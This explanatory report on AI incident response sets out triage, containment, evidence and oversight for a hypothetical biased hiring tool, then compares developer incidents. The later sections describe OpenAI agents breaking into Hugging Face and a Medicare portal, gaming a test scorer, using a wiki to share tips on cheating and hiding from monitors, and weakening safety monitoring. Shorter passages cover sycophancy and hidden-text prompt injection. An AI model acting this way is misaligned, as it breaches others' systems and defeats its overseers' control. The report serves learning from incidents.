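In triage, staff separate real incidents from false alarms and pass the real ones to someone who can fix them. At Microsoft, staff had to reassign 9.3% of the generative AI incidents that automated monitors found and 14.3% of those that people reported. An automatic alert often names the failing service, but a complaint may describe only what went wrong. The employer's complaint form should therefore ask for the application number, so that the analyst can look up the date and the version of the tool.

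Rerunning an application once proves little about a complaint if the tool's answers vary. If the tool misreads a particular diploma on one run in five, a single rerun will look fine 80% of the time. The analyst would need to rerun the application 14 times to bring the chance of missing such a fault below 5%.

### Severity

IT departments often rate an incident by how many users have lost a service. On that scale a biased screening tool would hardly register, because it is working normally for every recruiter. The employer needs a scale based on how many applicants may have lost a chance, and on whether recruiters can still give it back to them. It could use three levels:

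| Level | What triggers it | Whom the analyst calls | What happens to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One monthly ratio below 0.8, or one credible complaint, with no known cause | Head of recruitment and the provider's support desk, within two working days | It keeps running while recruiters read a sample of rejections |
| 2 | A low ratio together with a confirmed update, suitable people among the rejections, or a three-month ratio below 0.8 | Also the IT manager, the data protection lawyer and the provider's incident contact, the same day | The head of recruitment suspends it and recruiters screen by hand |
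| 3 | Wrong rejections that recruiters can't fully reverse, or a confirmed fault that lasted more than a month | Also a senior manager and outside lawyers, within an hour | It stays off until senior managers approve its return |

Each level also needs a time limit. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve, because staff left them open. The employer could raise a level 1 alarm to level 2 if nobody has explained it within ten working days.

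In the example, the ratio of 0.70 starts at level 1. It reaches level 2 when the provider confirms the update, and level 3 if some of the jobs have already gone to other people.

### Containment

Containment stops the harm before anyone knows the full cause. Each of the four main ways to do it works well only if someone has prepared it in advance.

| Means | What it does | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
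| Switching off a feature | Stops one function, such as automatic rejection, and leaves the rest running | A separate switch, a named person who may use it, and a test that the rest works without the feature |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | A stored copy of the old model, instructions, filters and settings, and a supplier that can still run it |
| Manual work | People take over the task | Staff with time and training, written criteria, and access to the applications outside the tool |
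| Narrower permissions | Keeps the system running but removes its power to do certain things, such as send email | A separate account for the system, a list of its permissions, and a way to withdraw each one |

Narrowing permissions matters most for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a database.

Deployers and providers can respond to an incident in different ways. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, deployers may need to disable applications and coordinate with providers, while providers may need to roll back models, revoke access or restrict what agents can do. The employer can't roll back the tool, and the provider may not be able to either if the company whose model it rents has retired the old version. Before signing the contract, the employer should find out how long previous versions stay available.

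Rollback ended 15.2% of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail. Another 19.7% ended without a repair, for example because a later retry succeeded. The employer can't count on a bias incident ending without a repair, because a biased model will stay biased until someone changes it.

Suspending the tool means recruiters have to screen every application themselves. If each one takes six minutes, 500 applications take 50 hours a month. Keeping the tool running and having recruiters read everything it rejects would still take about 41 hours, because it rejects 406 of the 500. Reading only the 86 rejections from group B would take less than nine hours and is a good way to investigate. As a lasting arrangement, though, it would give group B a second chance that the other group doesn't get, which could itself be unlawful.

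Once there is good evidence of a fault, the head of recruitment should suspend the tool. A mistaken suspension loses the employer some working hours, but if a faulty tool keeps running, an applicant may permanently lose a job to someone else. The choice is harder for a company with 50,000 applications a month, because screening them by hand would take 5,000 hours. Such a company can't rely on manual work and needs a rollback that it has already tested.

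### Saving the evidence

Containment can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A rollback may overwrite the faulty version, and clearing an agent's memory may delete the text that caused the failure. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry group, therefore tells responders to make forensic copies before containment. That is good advice when copying takes minutes, but not when it means leaving a harmful system running for days. Pausing the system without deleting anything avoids the conflict. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends withdrawing the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing connections, freezing its task queue and taking a snapshot of its working environment.

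The employer would suspend the tool first. The analyst would then save the month's applications, the tool's decisions and its settings, and ask the provider to keep a copy of the faulty version. The employer also has to stop any automatic deletion of old applications, or it may not be able to find the people it wrongly rejected.

### Telling people, and reconsidering the rejected applicants

The employer's first report to the provider will be incomplete, but the employer shouldn't delay it to fill the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues propose a report form on which people mark each date or number as known, estimated or unknown, and correct it in later reports. The employer could mark the ratio as known, the date of the update as estimated and the number of wrong rejections as unknown. Some incidents also trigger the legal reporting deadlines described earlier.

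Rerunning the month's 500 applications to check the fix also helps the analyst find the applicants who lost places because of the update. The update reduced group B's selections by six, but more than six people may have been affected. For example, if the restored version selects 20 people from group B, and only 11 of them are among the 14 whom the updated version selected, then nine people lost a place and three gained one. Group A's total stayed at 80, but some of its members may have lost places to others in the same group.

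About 7% of results change by chance, so about 35 of the 500 would differ in the rerun anyway. The rerun is therefore only useful for choosing which applications to look at again. A recruiter should read every application whose result changed and invite the people who meet the written criteria. The employer should let the three people who gained a place keep their invitations, because they did nothing wrong.

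If the job is still open, the reinstated applicants can join the interviews late. If not, the employer can offer them an interview for the next similar job. Either way, it should tell them what happened, because otherwise they can't know that they might have a claim. It can also compensate them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses to AI incidents in thousands of media reports. In one case, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The paper covers what organisations reportedly did but does not measure whether it helped.

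### Finding the cause

Chen and colleagues sorted the causes of the high-severity incidents at Microsoft into five groups:

- infrastructure, such as worn-out processors: 27.2%
- wrong or missing settings: 24.5%
- bugs in code: 21.5%
- incorrect use by customers: 14.1%
- mistakes by the staff running the service: 12.7%.

The same symptom could have several causes. Garbled text, for example, sometimes came from a faulty chip. None of the five groups covers what a model learned in training, so the study is a better guide to outages than to bias.

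*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework that covers system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are choices in how developers built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and surrounding code. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent had at the time. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term "cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume that it thinks like a person.

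Suppose the employer uses an agent to read applications and book interviews. An applicant hides a line of white text in a résumé instructing the agent to book an interview, and the agent does so. The missing filter for hidden text is a system factor, the résumé is a contextual factor, and the agent's treatment of the document's contents as an instruction is a cognitive error. The provider could add a filter or retrain the model, and the employer could require a recruiter to approve each booking.

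If the provider's model is the likely cause, the employer can test it even without being able to inspect it. The analyst could remove career breaks from copies of the saved group B applications and run them through the faulty version again. If selections rise from 14 to about 20, the update probably penalises career breaks, and the provider knows what to investigate.

### Records for investigators

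An investigator can seldom work out what an agent did from its final output. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden text from the user's request, or had distinguished them and followed the text anyway. They list three kinds of record that would help:

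- **Activity logs** contain the prompts, documents and web pages that went into the agent, its written reasoning, its actions and its output, all with times.
- **System documentation** includes the exact version, its settings, and a log of changes to the training, instructions and code.
- **Tool records** cover what the agent could do with each tool, what it tried to do, what came back, any errors, and the state of the tool before and afterwards, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

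The model's written reasoning can point to a false assumption, but it does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Repeating the incident requires access to the same version in the same environment, which often only the provider can give. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping organisational records, such as who approved an update and which safeguards were in place, and storing logs so that tampering can be detected.

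These logs contain personal data, so companies have good reason to delete them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. If the employer's provider also kept logs for 30 days and the update arrived on 1 March, the first logs would be deleted before the analyst did the March count in early April. If the analyst pooled three months of data, most of the logs would be gone by the time of the count. The employer should keep its own logs for longer than its slowest test takes to raise an alarm, plus the time needed to investigate.

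### Corrective action, reopening and closure

Restoring a service doesn't necessarily remove the cause of the incident. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the high-severity incidents at Microsoft, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. So in at least 14% of incidents, they restored the service some other way and still had a bug to fix. This is sensible when customers are waiting, provided somebody fixes the bug later.

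*SoK* recommends turning each incident into a test that later versions have to pass. The employer can add the wrongly rejected applications to the saved set it runs through every new version.

The employer can also use the saved set to test whether the system is ready to reopen. Suppose the set contains 300 applications from group B, and the approved version selected 60 of them while the faulty version selected 42. If 7% of decisions change by chance between runs, rerunning the same version would typically select four or five more or fewer applications. With a pass mark of 51 selections, a properly restored version would fail about one time in fifty, and the faulty version would pass about one time in thirty. It would take months to get an equally clear answer from the live ratio. The head of recruitment should set the pass mark before anyone runs the test, and check that group A's total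 has stayed about the same. If privacy law prevents the employer from keeping group labels for that long, it can use matched résumés instead.

Passing this test shows that the tool handles old applications as it used to, but the next applicants may differ. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how air traffic control organisations often run a changed system in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they use it. The employer can similarly run the tool in the background for a month while recruiters make the decisions. If the tool and the recruiters disagree much more often about group B than about group A, the employer keeps the tool out of use.

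Staff may also disagree about when an incident is over. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's draft form could mean either when the system was repaired or when the harm stopped or was remedied. If the employer closes the incident when the provider restores the old version, the rejected applicants may never hear from it. The employer should keep the incident open until recruiters have reconsidered everyone on the list and the corrective action is in place. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing the incident within one to two weeks of resolution, looking for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame, and giving every follow-up task an owner and a deadline.

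### Drills

The Coalition recommends discussing an imaginary incident every quarter, along with hands-on practice in reading logs, containing a fault and recovering from it. For the employer, an afternoon would be enough. The head of recruitment gives the analyst an invented monthly file with 14 selections from group B and times how long it takes until someone could switch off the tool. Recruiters then screen twenty applications by hand, and someone calls the provider's incident number outside office hours. This could reveal problems that are easy to fix in advance but would be serious during a real incident, such as only one person having the password or recruiters being unable to open applications without the tool.

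### How the Coalition's guide compares

The Coalition's guide covers the technical steps well. It makes one person, the incident commander, accountable for taking a model offline. It also lists what to log and adapts containment to the type of system. For a chatbot with memory, responders reset the memory and isolate the session, while for an agent they disable its tools.

However, it is a guide for security teams, and all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data or malicious instructions. It counts bias as a type of incident, tells organisations to keep a playbook for it, and calls for fairness checks before a system returns to full use, but it supplies no playbook for a tool that becomes biased without an attacker. For triage, it advises setting priorities by impact but doesn't define levels. Its response workflow includes telling users about an incident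 but has no step for reconsidering decisions about other people. The screening tool's users are the recruiters, so an employer could complete the workflow without contacting any applicants.

### Near misses

If a recruiter notices a misread diploma before the rejection goes out, that is a near miss. It can reveal the same weakness an incident would, but before anyone gets hurt.

Aviation systematically collects reports of near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. According to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), pilots and air traffic controllers can report to it without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that air traffic control organisations also log AI errors that don't lead to a safety incident.

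Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI in general. One reason is that people disagree about what to report. The public AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) adds that the existing databases are voluntary, use different definitions and reporting mechanisms, and offer organisations little incentive to disclose. Ezell and colleagues point to uncertainty about liability and the lack of a secure channel for sensitive logs.

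The public databases can't easily fill the gap, because they rely mainly on news reports and a near miss seldom makes the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, reports that only 5.8% of new incidents had received an official response since the database began recording responses. It also reports that media coverage generally lacks the technical detail developers would need to avoid the same mistake. In aviation, specialist investigators supply that detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a private channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models, but a biased hiring tool would fall outside its scope.

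*Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to add two principles from aviation to the EU's rules: separating reporting from liability and having independent investigators. Separating reporting from liability may suit aviation better than hiring. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, so they have a strong reason to report problems even without legal protection. An employer risks much less when its tool rejects the wrong person, and if reporting also shielded it from claims, applicants would lose one of the few ways they have to put pressure on it. A scheme could instead protect recruiters from discipline when they report a mistake, while leaving applicants' claims against the company intact.

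A wider duty to report would also create more work. A recruiter's decision to overrule the tool may reflect a near miss or an ordinary difference of opinion, and an authority that received every such case would struggle to find the important ones.

An employer can start its own log without waiting for a national scheme. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy-to-use reporting channels, protection for people who raise concerns, and a routine for turning their reports into new tests. Each time recruiters catch a mistake, they could log the application number and a one-sentence description. The diploma fault described earlier is so rare that the employer would see it at most three times a year and might dismiss each case as a one-off. A provider that collected logs from fifty such customers could see up to 150 cases a year, enough to notice that they all involve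 the same diploma format.

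## What have recent incidents shown about AI developers' responses?

Since April 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published accounts of failures in their own systems, detailed enough to trace the response from the first warning to the change in process. The companies wrote these accounts after the event and chose what to include, so it helps to compare them with reports from journalists, customers and affected organisations.

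### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

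The first warning came before launch, when some of the expert testers OpenAI employs to talk to each new model said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company has since said that this was the wrong decision.

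OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together made the model more prone to flattery. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The user trial had a similar weakness, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI watched the update for two days after launch, and by Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that widespread complaints preceded the rollback, and OpenAI also lists user feedback among the signals it was watching. The company published a short explanation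 on 29 April and a detailed one on 2 May. It admitted that it had not drawn attention to the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an odd personality, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trial looks good. This last change matters most because it allows testers to stop a launch over a problem that nobody has named yet, while a sycophancy test catches only sycophancy. Delaying a popular product because a few people have a bad feeling about it will still take some courage. The employer could adopt the same rule for its screening tool, so that if a new version passes its test on the saved applications but recruiters find its decisions strange, someone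 reads a sample of them before the version goes live.

### Anthropic's two post-mortems

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model. More complaints followed in March 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes these to three changes in the product built around the model.

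| What went wrong | Began | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray foreign characters and errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A bug in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | About 10 and 18 |
| Claude Code spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
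| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to keep answers short lowered quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic did not open an investigation into complaints that Claude's quality had declined until late August 2025, because at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

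On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much worse. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Staff might have suspected the link sooner if they had plotted the number of complaints against a log of every change, including routine ones.

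The third fault surfaced when engineers removed an old workaround. They had added it in December 2024 after noticing that the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then reached users.

Anthropic told users about the faults in stages. In August it announced that one model had been degraded for 56.5 hours. On 9 September, its status page notice *Model output quality* (2025) gave the dates of two faults, the first of which had begun 35 days earlier. It published the full post-mortem on 17 September, while the repair for customers who use Claude through Amazon was still under way.

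The fault would have been hard to diagnose in a hiring tool built on Sonnet 4. At the initial rate of 0.8%, it would have affected about four of the employer's 500 monthly applications, assuming one request per application. The employer would not normally read Anthropic's status page, because it buys the tool from a provider that rents the model. It would have heard about the fault only if the provider had passed on the notice.

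After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on live systems. Six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The new faults were in the settings, instructions and memory of Claude Code, which the earlier repairs had not covered. Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were unaffected, so this lapse in evaluation does not show that the earlier repairs had failed.

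The most serious of the 2026 faults, the lost reasoning, was missed by human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Many staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had, and two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and release riskier changes gradually. These measures address why Anthropic missed the faults, as well as the faults themselves.

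Communication was a weaker point. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejects the charge that it was not open and says it documented the causes in full. It had told users, inside the product, about the lower reasoning effort, and it could not have announced a bug it had not yet found. But the full explanation came on 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

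Some customers had measured the decline themselves. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's broader evaluations found that the instruction to be brief caused a 3% drop. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how bad the decline was overall. Still, a customer that keeps its own records can make a specific complaint, which is easier to investigate than a general impression that the model has got worse.

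### Grok's repeated failures

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automatic systems missed.

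Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July, explaining that an update had been live for 16 hours and that outdated code had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. By this account the change was an ordinary update, so a rule against unauthorised edits would not have prevented it. The monitoring team should have limited the damage, and 16 hours is a long time for a chatbot that posts in public. xAI did keep its promise to publish Grok's instructions, so outsiders could read a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

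A third failure began in late December 2025, when users got Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. In January 2026 X first restricted image generation to paying users, then announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok, its public replies had largely stopped producing such images, but the separate Grok chatbot still produced them in most of the reporters' attempts, even when they said that the person had not consented.

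### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report, both from 26 August, describe what its staff knew beforehand. Staff had three chances to respond before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
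|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the incident |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They opened an incident, took the service offline, withdrew credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
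| 7 July | | They resumed the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Staff began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20 July | Credentials in OpenAI's files matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |

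The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The repair had closed the weaknesses that responders knew about, but it did not address how the agents looked for new ones and shared what they found, because the people in charge did not know how much this was happening.

According to OpenAI's technical report, responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders responsible for the response still did not know that it existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. This makes the incident harder to excuse as a failure of detection. Two groups of staff had seen part of the problem, but the decision to restart was made without that information. Anyone who approves a restart needs to see the earlier alerts about the same system, including those judged harmless.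 At the employer, the head of recruitment should read the log of complaints and odd decisions before turning the screening tool back on.

OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for some of this. It deliberately ran the tests with fewer safeguards to learn what the models could do at their most capable. The agents' behaviour was also new and did not fit neatly into the company's categories of safety or security incident, so it was unclear which specialists should handle it. These points help explain why staff misjudged the warning in May, but they are less persuasive for 7 July, when the company already knew that agents had taken control of one of its internal services.

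OpenAI had monitoring software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it acknowledges that it used what it learned from the investigation to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may overstate how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

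OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly once it had made the connection. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, in a statement it labelled preliminary (OpenAI, 2026). On 28 July it added that its models had used four accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners. The first statement was partly wrong. It said the agents had broken in to get the test's answers, but investigators later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The error was acceptable because disclosing early meant other companies could start checking their own systems while the investigation continued.

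OpenAI's subsequent changes address the failure to pass warnings on. The company is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its return. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue by default. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to do so if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost.

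Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning in May, the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, and everything after the alert on 19 July. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts and could examine the agents' conduct in detail, but almost all the information about what OpenAI's staff did still comes from the staff themselves.

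ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study. OpenAI's report came a month later. Forlini found it noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's own report, which had appeared on 29 July with lines of code and evidence from the company's systems.

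### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a largely dormant German wiki about programming. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the findings of the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. For about two months the agents used the wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors, and made more than 15,000 edits. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after people connected with OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers took this as a sign that the company had found out and stepped in.

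OpenAI confirmed its role only after the Reuters story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the episode. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

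OpenAI said that the wiki was another example of a kind of misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, it wrote that it was "past time" to set one. There is indeed no standard, and the EU code's deadlines do not clearly cover a case like this. But a company does not need a standard to contact the owner of a website that its software has filled with thousands of messages. The moderators were spending their time cleaning up after the agents, and could only guess who operated them from account names such as "OpenAIResearcher".

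The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. A private report to a regulator can start an investigation, but it helps the moderators only if the regulator or the company also tells them.

### The Medicare portal

The longest delay involved an Australian government website. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

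Nobody noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched billions of past agent runs for similar behaviour, and its security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after documenting it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security weaknesses at 2.42 am. The agency checked that inbox once a day and began dealing with the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. On Monday, staff started testing whether the weakness was real, and on Tuesday they confirmed it. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator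 learned of the weakness nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

The agency caused some of this delay. But OpenAI probably made it worse by writing to an inbox for tip-offs, which leads staff to check whether a weakness exists, not to respond to a break-in that has already happened. OpenAI did state in the email that a model had read internal files, but a phone call to the agency's head of security would have been harder to overlook. Two weeks before sending the email, OpenAI had published a plan to clarify who decides when to notify affected organisations.

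OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The agency could have closed the weakness in August with very little information, even though a complete report is more useful than a partial one. In July, when Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, OpenAI had sent a preliminary notice within a day. In fairness, this is the only one of the three cases in which OpenAI told the affected organisation about something that nobody outside the company appears to have noticed.

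### The promised disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published the framework it had promised after the wiki story. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models act against what people intended, including which cases it will report and what each report will contain. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for staff to report safety problems. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had since disclosed cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

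The framework is better than waiting for journalists to report incidents. Its regular format makes incidents easier to compare, and employees can cite its written criteria when they think a case should be public. However, it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases qualify. Before the framework appeared, Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that extending the law to such incidents at every company would be a more durable solution. Outsiders can check the reports OpenAI publishes, but they cannot easily find out what it has left out.

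Researchers can wait for a carefully analyzed public report, but the owner of a breached website needs to hear within hours or days. A company therefore needs a separate deadline for telling the owner, which should run from the first credible evidence. If it runs from the end of the investigation, as it effectively did in OpenAI's handling of the Medicare case, the most complicated incidents will have the longest delays.

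### How the responses compare

The table measures delays from the start of each fault or intrusion, except where it states otherwise.

| Case | Time to recognise the problem | Who noticed | Time to tell those affected | Did the correction address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 3 days | Testers had doubts before launch; users and staff afterwards | 5 days to the first published explanation | Yes, on paper: it changed the launch rule as well as the model |
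| Claude, August 2025 | About 3 weeks to open an investigation | Users | 35 days to a notice with dates | Yes for the bugs; evaluations missed different faults in 2026 |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Over a week to trace the main bug | Users | 50 days from the first change to a full explanation | Probably, but the new checks need time to prove themselves |
| Grok, July 2025 | Less than a day | Users and staff | 4 days to a full explanation | It removed the faulty code; a different safeguard failed months later |
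| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 9 days after the break-in began, about 8 weeks after the first warning | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs | Same day OpenAI made the connection | Not on 5 July; the later changes do address escalation |
| German wiki, 2026 | OpenAI has not said | The site's moderators | OpenAI confirmed it publicly only after press reports | The activity stopped; the disclosure framework came later |
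| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Up to 55 days | OpenAI, in a search of old records | 84 days | OpenAI has admitted the delay and promised changes |

Users or other outsiders noticed most of these problems before the developer understood them. Faults caught before release don't normally become public incidents, so these cases don't show that internal checks usually fail. They do show that complaints can contain information missing from a developer's tests, and that a company needs a way to take complaints seriously before its own measurements confirm the problem.

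The speed of developers' responses also depended on how visible the failure was. GPT-4o's users could see its flattery, and anyone on X could see Grok's posts. The Medicare intrusion was not visible to the public, and OpenAI found it only because another incident had prompted a search. A biased screening tool is closer to the Medicare case, since each applicant sees only one decision.

The companies tended to correct the specific failure that had just occurred. xAI tightened its rules on unauthorised edits, but its next fault came from an ordinary update. Anthropic improved its server checks, but its next faults were in the product's settings. OpenAI's 2025 rule covered public model launches, but in 2026 its agents did damage during internal tests. None of these companies could have predicted exactly what would fail next, but each could have asked after the first incident where else the same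 weakness existed. Anthropic, for example, could have looked for other changes that could reach customers without a test sensitive enough to detect their effect.

The employer can't make its provider's supplier respond faster, but it can ask the provider for a contract term requiring notice within, say, two working days of the first credible evidence of a fault, even if the cause is still unknown. The notice should go to a named person and to a shared inbox that staff read several times a day. The employer should send a test message to both during its drills.

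## How can human oversight stay effective month after month?

In some of these incidents, people were already watching, as OpenAI's on-call staff were before the Hugging Face breach. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes. An overseer has to notice a fault and be able to act on it, and noticing gets harder the longer a system runs without obvious trouble.

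### Three forms of oversight

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, supervise a stream of decisions and step in when necessary, or govern the system as a whole. At the employer, a recruiter who reads every rejection before the letter goes out is approving each decision. The analyst who does the monthly count and the head of recruitment who can suspend the tool are supervising the stream of decisions. Senior managers govern the system when they decide which jobs to use it for, what selection-rate ratio is acceptable and whether to keep it.

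| What the person needs | To approve each decision | To supervise a stream | To govern the system |
|---|---|---|---|
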